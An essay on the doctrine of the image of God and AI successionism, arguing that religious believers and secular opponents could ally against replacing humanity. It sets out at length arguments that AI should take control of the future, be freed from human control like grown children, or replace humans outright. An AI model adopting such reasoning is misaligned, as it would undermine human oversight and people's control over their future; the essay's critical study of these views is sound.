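# The Image of God and AI Successionism: Religious Human Exceptionalism as Common Ground Against Replacing Humanity

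## The image of God, AI successionism and the proposed alliance

The image of God (in Latin, *imago Dei*) is the teaching, from the first chapter of Genesis, that God made human beings in his image and likeness. Jews and Christians hold this teaching, and Muslims hold a similar one, though Islam puts more emphasis on the honour God has given to humankind and on the human role as God's steward on earth. Lumbreras (2022), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Change Our Understanding of the Imago Dei?*, connects the teaching with the conviction that people are ends and never means, and with the religious case for human rights.

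AI successionism, a much newer idea than the doctrine of the image of God, is the view that it would be acceptable, or good, for artificial intelligence (AI) to replace humanity or take over the direction of the future. It seems to have few supporters, but some of them build AI professionally.

The doctrine of the image of God seems opposed to AI successionism, so perhaps religious communities and secular opponents of succession should be allies. Religious communities are large, and many of their members already believe that humans have a standing no machine shares. Their support could help secular opponents. Whether the alliance would work depends a good deal on what the doctrine commits a believer to, which is a reason to start with the texts.

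### The passages in Genesis

The image of God is an important doctrine, but it rests on little text. Søes, in *Image of God (Imago Dei)*, counts three explicit mentions in the Old Testament, all early in Genesis, and reads the second and third as echoes of the first.

In Genesis 1:26–28, on the sixth day of creation, God has already made the animals. He announces, "Let us make human beings in our image, after our likeness," and gives them dominion over the fish, the birds and the land animals. He then creates them, male and female, blesses them, and tells them to multiply, fill the earth and subdue it. This charge is called the dominion mandate. The passage therefore gives human beings both a status and a task. According to *Genesis, Chapter 1*, in the annotated Bible published by the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), the word "image" conveys both, meaning that human beings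 have value in themselves and that their task is to rule on God's behalf.

Genesis would have surprised ancient readers by giving a royal title, the image of God, to everybody, women included. As Middleton (2015) explains in *Image of God*, Egyptian and Mesopotamian kings were called the "image" of a god, and their subjects took the king for that god's representative on earth, much as a statue made the god present in a temple. Ordinary people had no such rank. In comparable stories of the time, according to the USCCB editors, the gods created humans as slaves to do their menial work.

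They did not give anyone unlimited power along with it. Kings in the Bible had limited dominion, and prophets criticised them. Middleton also argues that "subdue" sounds more violent now than it did then, when it meant hard work at farming, herding and other crafts. On this reading, the mandate includes technology. A few chapters later humans build the first city and invent musical instruments and metalworking, and Middleton counts all of this as the work of image-bearers. So someone can oppose AI successors because of Genesis without opposing the building of machines.

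The command to be fertile and multiply, also in the first passage, bears directly on succession. The USCCB editors read it as one of humanity's two basic tasks, "to continue in existence through generation", and suggest that it would have had special meaning for Israelites in exile, who feared that their nation might not survive.

Genesis 5:1–3 opens a genealogy by repeating that God made humans in his likeness. It then reports that Adam, at the age of 130, fathered Seth in his own likeness and after his own image. USCCB's *Genesis, Chapter 5* takes the genealogy to trace the divine image from Adam to Noah. According to the passage, then, the image passes from parent to child by birth. The passage also comes after Adam and Eve's disobedience in Eden, which suggests that humans kept the image when they sinned. Martin Luther, however, taught that humanity lost the image in the Fall, a view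 Søes finds hard to reconcile with this passage or the next one.

Genesis 9:6 comes after the Flood, when God allows Noah's family to eat animals, which humans had not done before, but demands an accounting for every human life. The verse bans murder and makes death at human hands the penalty, because God made humans in his image. This is the first time the image is given as a reason for a rule. USCCB's *Genesis, Chapter 9* calls it the basis of every individual's dignity and the reason that nobody may violently attack another person. In a Jewish study sheet on the chapter, Hecht-Koller concludes that human beings are sacred, and points out the paradox that killing before the Flood brought no retribution, while the shedding of human blood now requires that more blood be shed.

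Christians can add a little from the New Testament, where most references to God's image concern Christ. Middleton finds only two passages there that apply the image to humans as God created them. One, James 3:9, gives it as a reason not to curse people.

Genesis never defines the image of God. Interpreters have located it in human reason, in the relationship of humans with God and one another, and in the royal task, and Søes reports that they have reached no consensus in two thousand years. For most of that time the answer had little practical importance, because no machine could reason.

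### Succession and the terms around it

Human exceptionalism is the view that human beings have a value or status that no other earthly being or artefact shares. It is a claim about status rather than skill, so someone who holds it will think that a newborn baby matters in a way that a chess program does not, even though the program beats every living grandmaster. Belief in the image of God is one ground for this view, and there are also secular grounds.

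Theologians have experience separating human standing from human abilities, because those abilities keep turning up elsewhere. *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Dorobantu, 2022) describes how most theologians once identified the image of God with some uniquely human intellectual power. Then biologists found at least the rudiments of most such powers in other animals. Many theologians adopted less vulnerable views, locating the image in what God calls humans to do or in the relationships humans can have. AI now also challenges the claim that these intellectual powers are uniquely human.

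AI successionism is the view that it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI to replace humanity. This is a judgement rather than a forecast, so a researcher who expects machines to displace humanity and worries about it is not a successionist. Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* describes ideologies that present the replacement of humanity as something other than a catastrophe. People often combine the forecast with the judgement. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, argues both that succession to AI is inevitable and that people should not resist it.

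AI successionism comes in two versions. Control successionists think AI should steer the future, whether or not humans survive. They would accept a world in which AI systems ran every government and economy as they judged best, while billions of people lived in comfort with no say in anything that mattered. Experiential successionists think a world with no humans could be as good as a human one, or better, if machines capable of joy and curiosity had spread across the galaxy. A person could welcome government by AI and still be appalled at human extinction, so the first view doesn't imply the second. Genesis 1:28 touches on both, since in it God tells humans to multiply and to rule.

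Transhumanism is the project of using technology to enhance human beings beyond their present limits. A brain implant that gave its user a perfect memory would be a mild example, and copying a whole mind into a computer an extreme one. Transhumanists generally want humanity to carry on in some form. Posthumanism has several academic meanings, but here it means the view that humanity should or will give way to beings that are no longer human. Those beings might be AIs or our own descendants after enough genetic engineering, so posthumanism is broader than AI successionism. The line between transhumanism and posthumanism is not always clear in practice. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a New York symposium on AI successors attended by both transhumanists and posthumanists. One biologist there is hard to classify because he hoped to merge humans with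 AI and then let the AI direct its own evolution and ours.

Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Dorobantu uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's sketch of three ways such a system might operate: an "oracle" would answer questions, a "genie" would carry out commands, and a "sovereign" would govern the world with an open-ended mandate. The sovereign is equivalent to control succession. Dorobantu doubts that it would have to arrive by force. People already let algorithms trade shares, choose what they read and decide how much they may borrow, and they complain about losing control but do little to reverse it. He finds it easy to imagine them voluntarily handing over most or all power, gradually and for the sake of convenience.

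Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims and values that its makers or users intend. If a hospital asks an AI to shorten its waiting list, an aligned system finds ways to treat patients sooner, while a misaligned one might delete their names. Most AI companies try to align their systems with human values. The successionists in Vox's account think this is wrong, because AIs could become our moral superiors and we would be holding them down. However, alignment does not by itself rule out succession, since an AI could be aligned with a maker who wanted humanity replaced.

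### Why the question is live in 2026

Until recently, a theologian could treat most of this as a thought experiment. In January 2022, Lumbreras found it conceivable that chatbots would soon pass for human in conversation. That December, Dorobantu was still citing a 2014 survey of 550 AI experts, whose median estimate was a 50% chance of human-level AI by the 2040s. The AI systems of late 2026 can do far more than any that either of them could have tried at the time.

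Some technologists now openly support succession. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price, who calls them "cheerful apocalyptics". According to Vox, the view is influential and is spreading beyond Silicon Valley. These are reporters' impressions, and an invitation-only gathering is not a representative sample, so this evidence shows that successionists exist in influential circles but not how many there are.

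Pope Leo XIV defended human dignity in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching), and religious groups have signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration alongside AI safety organisations. These shared signatures look like the beginning of an alliance, but people seldom explain in full why the two groups would be natural allies.

### The alliance argument

It runs in five steps:

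1. Human beings bear God's image, and so have a special worth that they did nothing to earn.
2. No artefact bears God's image.
3. Therefore AI may not replace humanity.
4. Therefore AI must stay subordinate to human flourishing.
5. People who accept premises 1 to 4 will work with secular opponents of succession.

The "therefore" in premises 3 and 4 marks them as conclusions from the earlier premises, and they in turn serve as premises for the alliance. The five premises are different kinds of claims, and different kinds of evidence bear on them.

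The claim that humans bear God's image is theological, and people who dispute it or its meaning argue from scripture and tradition. The claim that human worth follows from that image is a moral one. If this worth is unearned, in the sense that it does not depend on ability, then nobody loses it by being less able than a machine.

The claim that no artefact bears the image is theological too, but it may have an empirical side. Evidence about what machines can do is relevant if the image consists in reason or some other capacity, but is much less likely to settle the question if it consists in God's having chosen humans for a relationship or a task. The claim also needs its own defence, because a believer can be sure that humans bear the image without being sure that machines never could. Lumbreras raises the possibility that machines bear it indirectly, because image-bearers made them in their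 own image.

The ban on replacement moves the argument from what humans are worth to a moral claim about what anyone may do. This step relies on an assumption missing from the list, that it is wrong to replace beings that have this worth with beings that lack it, however intelligent or happy the new beings are. "Replace" is also ambiguous. It could mean killing everyone, a slow decline in births while machines fill the gap, or a transfer of power in which nobody dies.

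The demand that AI stay subordinate to human flourishing is also moral, though it includes the factual question of whether people could flourish under an AI that did not answer to them. Secular people make the same demand in nearly the same words. Brad Carson, a former US congressman, did not rely on Genesis when he told the successionists in Vox's report that he wanted AI to be a tool that allows human flourishing.

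Carson's case also shows that a secular partner in the alliance could reject the whole idea of God's image but would have to accept that AI must not replace humanity and must serve human flourishing. The political philosopher John Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same political principle for different underlying reasons.

Whether believers will join the coalition is an empirical question. Someone might accept the theology of the image of God and of AI's proper place, and still stay out because they distrust the other members, have more pressing causes, or expect God to handle the matter. The evidence has to come from what religious people tell pollsters, what their institutions sign, and what they do afterwards.

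## What AI successionists claim and why

AI successionists reject the claim that AI must not replace humanity, for several different reasons. The Genesis teaching that humans are made in the image of God directly addresses the view that machines will lead better lives than people, because that view is about worth. The teaching has much less bearing on the view that nobody can stop the machines, which is about power.

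### Forecasts, control and experience

Some people who sound like successionists are only forecasting. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with an employee of a big AI lab who believed that once superintelligence arrives, there will be no alternative to permanent rule by an AI, which he hoped would be benevolent. He told her it was not the outcome he preferred, but he feared it less than everyone dying. Presumably he would change his mind if someone showed him a way to keep humans in charge.

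Most academic writing about AI takeover also treats it as a danger. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) review that literature in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* and complain that few authors define control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The definition is useful here because people living comfortably under an AI government could still reliably achieve their goals but lose much of their ability to set attainable ones.

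A control successionist finds that arrangement acceptable, or even right. The view comes in degrees. In its mild form, AI systems take over work that human officials do badly. For example, an AI that nobody could bribe might award building permits more fairly than a town council, while voters could still decide the rules. Many people who are not successionists would accept that. In its strong form, humans should not make any of the judgements that steer the world, perhaps not even those that steer their own lives. The essayist Scott Alexander has defended something like this for an ideal case. According to *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026), Alexander thinks that if a superintelligence had godlike intelligence and benevolence, people should ask it to arrange the universe as it saw fit.

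Experiential successionists can accept a future with no humans in it. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward), told a journalist in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that biological extinction was not the point, because the light of humanity "can go on without meat humans". Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI scientist, told the same journalist that this was playing dice with humanity's future and that he thought it should be a crime.

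The arguments below differ in which of these two versions they support.

### Species membership is morally irrelevant

At a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls the argument in his book *Life 3.0*, and Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* retells it. In Tegmark's telling, Page accused Musk of being a "speciesist". Speciesism means giving a being more or less moral weight merely because of its species. Philosophers had used the word mainly to criticise how people treat animals, but Page used it to defend machines.

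Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. A being matters morally because of what it is like: whether it is conscious, whether it can suffer or be glad, whether it can love and understand.
2. Artificial minds could have all of these traits.
3. To prefer one being to another with the same traits, merely because of its species or the material it is made of, is a bias like racism or sexism.
4. Therefore nobody may prefer a human future to an artificial one merely because it is human.

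The claim that machines could be conscious is the one most people doubt, but there is a serious case for it. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, a paper in *Bioethics*, starts from the evidence that interactions between neurons ultimately control what we do. If engineers can copy the function of neurons, he argues, they should be able to build creatures that act as we do. He admits that such creatures might still feel nothing. But we attribute experiences to other animals because similar brain processes make them behave like us, and he thinks we would be under considerable pressure to reason the same way about machines.

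A thought experiment also supports the charge of bias. If people discovered that a close friend of thirty years was an artificial being, and that the friend had not known either, most would not conclude that the friend's grief at a funeral had never mattered, provided they believed the grief was real.

Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, restates the case for replacing humanity, which he once believed but no longer does. He finds it hard to fault at the physical level, writing that nothing about humans is physically special unless they have souls or some other metaphysical endowment. Many religious readers will say that humans do have souls, and would rely on this exception to reject the case.

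Even if all its premises are true, the argument shows at most that humans and similar artificial minds deserve equal concern. Equal concern does not by itself justify replacing humans, just as ending a preference for men gives an employer no reason to fire the men who already work there. To justify replacement, a successionist also has to show that the artificial future would be better.

### Artificial minds could hold more value than humans

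Shiller attempts exactly that. His conclusion is that humanity should engineer its own extinction and give the planet's resources to artificial creatures with better lives. He reaches it as follows:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds with whatever morally relevant traits they choose, including consciousness, joy, creativity and the capacity for friendship.
2. They will be able to leave out the failings that make human lives worse, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
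3. When people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those future beings are.
4. Resources are finite, and the land, energy and materials that support human lives could support better artificial ones more efficiently.
5. Humanity could die out in comfort, so the cost to existing people would be low.
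6. Therefore, once such creatures are possible, humanity should make way for them.

Shiller's argument depends heavily on a duty to improve the lives of future generations, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. He defends it by appealing to a more widely accepted principle, that it is wrong to enrich ourselves if future generations lose far more than we gain. He has in mind cases like burning coal for profit. It is hard to explain why this is wrong, because a large change in energy policy also changes who meets whom and therefore which children are born. People living in a hotter world in 2200 could not say that a cleaner policy would have made them better off, because other people would have lived in their place.

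Most of us still think the coal-burners did wrong. Shiller reasons that if they did, the wrong must lie in choosing a future with less well-being when one with more was available, rather than in making any particular person worse off. By that standard, a generation that declines to create a much happier population also chooses the future with less well-being. He adds that nearly every large policy does some harm in the distant future, so a morality that counted those harms but not the benefits would forbid almost everything.

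He then extends an idea from medical ethics. The philosopher Julian Savulescu argues that parents who can choose among possible children should choose the one likely to have the best life. Savulescu had embryos in mind, but Shiller regards it as morally irrelevant that the best available children might be made of silicon.

Shiller's proposal for human extinction rules out force and suicide, and would not bar anyone from having natural children. Each human generation might instead be much smaller than the last. He says the final humans need not be lonely, since they would have their artificial descendants for company. He declines to call replacement an obligation, describing it only as "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

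He considers three objections:

- Struggle and imperfection may make human lives richer. Shiller agrees that a life with no obstacles might be meaningless, but he thinks it very unlikely that humans happen to have the ideal amount of misery. Designers could give artificial creatures the right amount, including, if it helped, a history of failed romances.
- Medicine might perfect humans instead. He expects it to be easier to build good lives from scratch than to repair a body that was never made for repair, and even perfected humans would still need farmland.
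- Humans add to the world's diversity. He answers that artificial creatures could vary far more than people do, and that a small number of humans could live on in small communities for diversity's sake.

In a footnote, Shiller finds it about equally plausible that people should also eradicate and replace all animal life, because wild animals suffer so much. He says that his argument may be read as a *reductio*, a demonstration that a set of assumptions must contain an error because it leads to an unacceptable conclusion. He suggests three places to look for the error. Perhaps artificial minds are impossible, or we could never know that we had made one. Perhaps we owe little to future generations. Or perhaps human value is not so easy to replace.

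The image of God is relevant to the doubt about whether human value can be replaced. Shiller asks what in us could be irreplaceable, and the obvious candidate he finds is naturalness, which he dismisses as ad hoc. A status conferred by God is another candidate. It would not be a quality of human lives that engineers could copy or improve on, so his replies about imperfection and diversity would not address it.

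Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, makes a grander claim than Shiller, who measures lives by their well-being. Faggella ranks kinds of being, and has written of an intelligence as far above man as man is above rodents. He calls what matters "potentia", which Shapiro takes to mean something like the spark of life. On Shapiro's reading, Faggella thinks humans have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

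### AI is humanity's child and heir

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave this idea its best-known name in the title of his 1988 book, *Mind Children*. In a passage that Kulveit quotes, Moravec says future machines alarm him less than they alarm many other people because he thinks of them as our progeny, "built in our image and likeness, ourselves in more potent form".

The words come from Genesis 1:26, with humans in the place of God. They also recall Genesis 5:3, where Adam fathers Seth in his own likeness. Moravec has therefore borrowed the language in which the Bible describes both creation and parenthood, and his case depends on running the two together:

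1. Humans create AI and pass on to it what they know, so AI is humanity's offspring in every sense that matters except the biological one.
2. Good parents guide and teach their children, and then let them go their own way.
3. Good parents are glad, and do not feel robbed, when capable children outlive them and inherit what they had.
4. Therefore humanity should guide AI while it is young, stop trying to control it, and be glad to leave it the world.

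As adoptive parents know, a child need not be a blood relative. Every human generation also hands the world to successors it cannot control. People who were adults in 1850 have no say in what happens now, and many of them would have been appalled by it. If humans survive for another ten thousand years, their values may be as strange to us as an AI's would be. A successionist can fairly ask why we should mind AIs inheriting the world but not those distant descendants.

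In another passage that Kulveit quotes, Sutton says that people do not treat their children as machines they have to control, and that AI will be no different. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, an account of one of his talks, reports that he questioned whether AI systems need to share human goals at all. The comparison with children supports control succession most directly, since it is an argument against keeping control. It supports the experiential version only if the AI systems are conscious.

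Sutton's prediction about how AI will learn slightly weakens the comparison of AI to humanity's children. In *The future of AI*, a talk at a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) predicted that AI would stop learning mainly from human data and learn from its own experience instead. Such a system would take less from human culture than today's chatbots do, so it would resemble humans less. He could reply that children also learn a great deal that their parents never taught them.

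A milder version does not end in humanity's replacement. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that making such beings could give our own lives more meaning, partly because they could provide a "collective afterlife", meaning human-like lives that go on in this universe after we have died. A person could accept his argument and also hope for human grandchildren.

### Succession is inevitable, so people should welcome it

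When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Sutton in September 2025, they ended on succession to AI. A blogger's summary of the conversation, *the bitter lesson and the era of experience*, sets out Sutton's grounds for thinking it inevitable. The list below follows that summary as far as the forecast, and then adds what the argument needs in order to reach a judgement:

1. Humanity has no unified way to stop the development of AI.
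2. Researchers will eventually understand how intelligence works.
3. They will then probably build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent systems will gain influence.
5. Therefore power and resources will pass to AI, or to humans whom AI has augmented.
6. People should welcome what is inevitable, or at least what is inevitable and part of the universe's development.
7. Therefore people should welcome succession.

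Sutton's prediction is hard to dismiss, because no world government exists to enforce a ban, and any country that stops has to trust its rivals to stop too. But the prediction is broader than AI succession, since a world run by people with enhanced brains would also fulfil it.

The judgement rests on the premise that people should welcome the inevitable. In the Los Angeles talk, Sutton presented AI as the universe's inevitable next step and said that people who see it this way should embrace it with courage and pride. According to the blogger's summary, he sees a major transition from replicating life to designed intelligence. He therefore treats the direction of cosmic history as a reason to favour succession.

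Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement and wrote about it under the name Beff Jezos, appeals to physics. In a passage that Kulveit quotes, Verdon argues that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more energy from its surroundings, and that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which it has done so. One aim of e/acc is to speed this process up. As stated, the principle gives human beings no special place, since they are only one arrangement of matter that captures energy and another might capture more.

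A more practical version of the argument requires no faith in the universe. If nobody can prevent succession, people can only choose how it happens and who starts it. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded a company that aims to automate work, say in an essay that Kulveit cites that the only real choice is between hastening the revolution and waiting for others to begin it. Sutton warns against centralised control based on fear and recommends decentralised cooperation between people and AI. One reason might be that if machines are going to become more powerful than us, it would be unwise to keep them confined until then.

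If succession is inevitable, people have a reason to adapt but little reason to be pleased. Teslo's lab employee believes almost everything on Sutton's list up to the forecast, yet he is not pleased at all. A successionist who wants him to rejoice needs a further claim, such as that the successors will live better lives or that they are our children. The argument from inevitability is therefore the weakest of the four on its own, though it can make the others feel more urgent.

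### Conditions, gatherings and disputed labels

Faggella says the moral aim of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor", a mind so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it decide, in humanity's place, where life goes next. He held a symposium on the idea for AI researchers, philosophers and technologists at a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. *WIRED* covered the event in June 2025, and the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted the report. In his invitation, Faggella said the event was about a "posthuman transition", as opposed to AI that forever serves humanity as a tool.

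The condition rules out a system that killed everyone because of a programming error, as well as a powerful machine without wisdom. So Faggella has his own reason to object to a careless race to build superintelligence, and on that narrow point he could agree with religious opponents of AI successionism. They would disagree once someone built a system that met his condition.

Sigal Samuel described the September 2025 New York symposium for Vox in May 2026. She describes successionists as people who see AI as humanity's rightful heir. Among the attendees, the biologist hoped to merge with AI, while Brad Carson wanted it to remain a tool. Samuel sides with humanism.

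In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026), a critic of Silicon Valley's ideas about the future, objects to the label that Samuel and other journalists use. Torres argues that many technologists reject AI successionism but still want posthumans to displace our biological species. They hope to become the posthumans themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. By the definitions used so far, these people are posthumanists but not AI successionists, and Torres complains that the narrower term lets them escape notice. The warning is a fair one for a religious coalition, since a campaign against AI successors would not address people who plan to turn humans into something else.

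Other cases are harder to classify. In October 2026 Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and then does little else. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many people took Musk to mean that AI should replace humanity, including the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who called the post terrifying. If this reading is right, Musk has moved some way towards Page's view since 2015. But the post is a single sentence, and Musk did not say in it what should happen to humans.

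Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, denied in late November 2026 that he or Anthropic supports "handoverism." *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) defines this as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future, which is close to control successionism. Williams still thinks it reasonable to infer support from Amodei's writing, and says that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. A critic's inference is weak evidence against a plain denial, so it would be a mistake to count Amodei as a supporter on this basis.

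### Why the idea spreads among AI developers

Kulveit asks why people find successionism attractive, leaving aside whether it is true. He argues that it relieves a conflict felt by people who build AI. Most of them know the argument that minds far more powerful than ours might not stay under our control. Yet they are working to create such minds, and almost everyone wants to believe they are doing good.

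He finds other sources of discomfort too. It is sad to think that machines will make human achievements look small, and dreadful to think about extinction. People like to be on the winning side of history. Centuries of experience have also taught them that technology generally makes life better, and warnings about AI clash with that lesson. Believing that the builders are heroes, that history is with them and that the future will be good would relieve these discomforts, and successionism includes all three beliefs. An engineer who accepts it no longer has to worry that the project might end humanity, because that outcome now counts as part of the achievement.

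Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest among people who work closest to advanced AI and to grow as the technology improves. He thinks fewer people relieve it by adopting successionism than by telling themselves that the risk is low or that it is better for responsible companies to build advanced AI first.

He also explains why the arguments take the form they do. Many people in Western countries grew up admiring the heroes of the civil rights movement, so an appeal to widen the moral circle again, to include digital minds, already sounds right to them. Users are also more likely to protect a chatbot that claims to be conscious and forms a bond with them, and beliefs about AI rights could spread along with such chatbots.

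The account is plausible, but Kulveit offers no survey or experiment to support it, and some of his examples fit poorly. He lists the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* among the sources successionism draws on, but in the lines Kulveit quotes, Andreessen insists that humans will always be the masters of technology.

Explaining why people believe something does not show that it is false. Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he argues for this separately, in an appendix. One reader commented that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety, and someone could also write it about religion. A sceptic might say that people believe in the image of God because they like to feel special. Believers would rightly answer that this does not show the doctrine is false, and they should allow successionists the same reply.

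### How common the view is

Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of AI researchers whether they would welcome succession. Surveys of researchers have tended to collect forecasts, such as the 2014 survey Dorobantu cited, which covered the arrival of human-level AI. As Teslo's lab employee illustrates, we can infer little about what people hope for from what they forecast.

The remaining evidence is the impressions of people who know the field. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and critic of the industry, said in remarks quoted by Futurism that few people hold the belief but that they hold very influential positions. Shapiro describes a small but growing chorus. Their numbers may matter less than usual because so few people can build the most advanced systems. Qureshi, summarising an interview on this subject, reports the concern that a handful of developers' private beliefs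 could shape decisions for everyone.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) provides indirect evidence about how common successionism is. It used a group of language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running science and technology interview series, and compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about whether AI threatens human existence. The two sides differed mainly over forecasts and over cause and effect. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treated human extinction as unacceptable. If successionism were widespread among prominent guests, more of them would probably disagree about that. The evidence is limited because the guests of one podcast are an unrepresentative sample, and because speakers left more than 40% of their value judgements unstated, so the models had to infer them.

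Control successionism may be considerably more common. Williams reports an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover to AI, and that the share is higher inside the AI companies. The estimate is informal and may mix people who want AI rule with people who only prefer it to extinction. If the true share is even half that, a church that signs a statement alongside AI safety researchers will have some partners who want humanity to survive but do not particularly want it to stay in charge.

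## What the image of God consists in, and whether a machine could have it

The alliance argument includes the premise that no artefact bears God's image. Many believers would think this too obvious to need defending, but whether it is true depends on what the image is, and Genesis leaves that open. Most of the answers that theologians have given fall into four groups:

- On the substantive reading, the image is a capacity that belongs to human nature, usually reason. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century Catholic theologian, held this view.
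- On the functional reading, the image is the office of ruling the earth as God's representative. J. Richard Middleton, an Old Testament scholar, defends it.
- On the relational reading, the image is the relationship in which human beings stand with God and with one another. Karl Barth, a Swiss Protestant theologian of the twentieth century, gave the most influential version, and Noreen Herzfeld, who teaches both computer science and theology, has applied it to AI.
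- On the Christological reading, Jesus Christ is himself the image of God. Other people are in the image because God created them according to it and intends them to become like Christ. John Kilner, an American evangelical ethicist, defends this view.

Herzfeld (2002), in *Creating in Our Own Image*, distinguished substantive, functional and relational readings of the image of God, and noticed that AI researchers had followed the same three ideas in deciding what to copy from humans. Some tried to write reason down as symbols and rules. Others built programs to do particular human jobs, such as playing chess, even if the programs worked quite differently from a person. Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if people conversing with it by text could not tell it from a human, which makes intelligence a matter of relating to others.

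One imaginary case can test all four readings. Suppose an AI reasons, governs and converses better than any human. It answers questions that have puzzled physicists for a century. For ten years it has run a country's budget, hospitals and fisheries, and in that time people's health has improved and fish stocks have recovered. It is the best listener most of its users have ever met, and thousands of them turn to it first when a parent dies. Does this machine bear the image of God?

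### If the image is reason

On the substantive reading, the image of God is a quality people have, such as reason. Herzfeld stresses that such a quality is supposed to exist apart from any action that demonstrates it, so a person keeps the image even while asleep. According to Lumbreras's summary, Augustine found the image in the mind's memory, intellect and will, which mirror the three persons of the Trinity. Aquinas located it in our intellectual nature. Both men had learned from Greek philosophers, who considered reason the most godlike human faculty and the one that separates people from animals.

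If the image of God is the power to reason, and we recognise that power by what it produces, a capable machine seems to have the image. When Herzfeld was writing, programs built on symbols and rules could pass a calculus exam but failed at things a two-year-old can do, such as recognising a face in different settings or following a simple story. AI systems have since proved major theorems that had defeated human mathematicians. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which about 10,000 AI agents found in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. On that view of the image, it is hard to see why a human with a modest talent for algebra has it and this system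 does not.

A defender of the substantive reading can reply that producing a proof is different from understanding one. Lumbreras explores this reply, suggesting that if the tasks machines have mastered are mechanical, then perhaps human uniqueness lies in subjective experience, which she calls interiority. What matters about chess would then be enjoying the strategy rather than playing well. She compares AI to a cockatoo that has learned to say "I missed you". A child who says this has learned words and grammar and used them to express a feeling, whereas the bird has copied a sound. A machine trained to win human approval may similarly learn to display whatever signs of feeling the people judging it look for.

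This is a good reason to distrust a machine's account of its feelings, but it doesn't prove that the machine has none. Lumbreras accepts that nobody can observe interiority directly, and she allows that some other technology, perhaps quantum computing, could produce it. Her suggestion that experience is the core of the image also implies that animals share in the image, since they have experiences too, and many believers will dislike that.

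The more traditional argument for excluding machines is that they have no soul. Okeke (2025), in *Towards a Socio-Theological Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the human person as a composite of body and soul, and so as a bridge between the material and spiritual worlds. He argues that AI is not such a composite and therefore has neither will nor rationality. He calls AI *imago hominis*, the image of the human being. His conclusion depends almost entirely on the premise about the soul, because without it a system that proves theorems looks quite rational. Dorobantu warns theologians not to rely too heavily on that premise. Unless they accept a strong separation of mind and body, which most contemporary philosophers reject, they still have to explain what makes something a self.

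Some of the theologians who identified the image with intellect did not reserve it for humans. Aquinas argued in the *Summa Theologiae* that angels have a more perfect intellectual nature than people do and, in that respect, are more in God's image. In *An Image of God for an Era of AI*, Russell Moore, editor in chief of the American evangelical magazine Christianity Today, argues that Christians should never have thought intelligence was exclusive to humans, since the Bible calls the serpent in Eden crafty and speaks of the Devil's schemes. Someone who holds the substantive reading and becomes convinced that a machine really understands would therefore have a precedent for accepting a nonhuman bearer of the image.

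### If the image is an office

Middleton (1994), in *The Liberating Image?*, thinks theologians who looked for the image in reason asked the wrong question. They wanted to know how humans are like God and unlike animals, and they answered in terms that would probably not have occurred to the writer of Genesis. Middleton defines the image as a royal office in which humans are God's representatives and agents in the world, authorised to share in his rule over it.

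His evidence goes beyond the ancient custom of calling kings the image of a god. God behaves like a king throughout the first chapter of Genesis. He creates by decree, and Middleton takes "Let us make" as addressed to a heavenly court. In Psalm 8, God makes humans little less than divine and puts everything under their feet. Gerhard von Rad, a German scholar whom Herzfeld quotes, compared God's placing of human beings on earth to the way powerful kings put up statues of themselves in provinces where they did not appear in person, as a sign of their claim to rule.

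This is the leading view among Old Testament scholars. In 1994, Middleton would have guessed that about 85% of them agreed with it, until he read a survey of a century of research that put the agreement considerably higher. He still called it the mainstream view in *Further Thoughts on the Imago Dei* (2014). It has been less popular with theologians who write about doctrine in general, many of whom prefer the relational reading.

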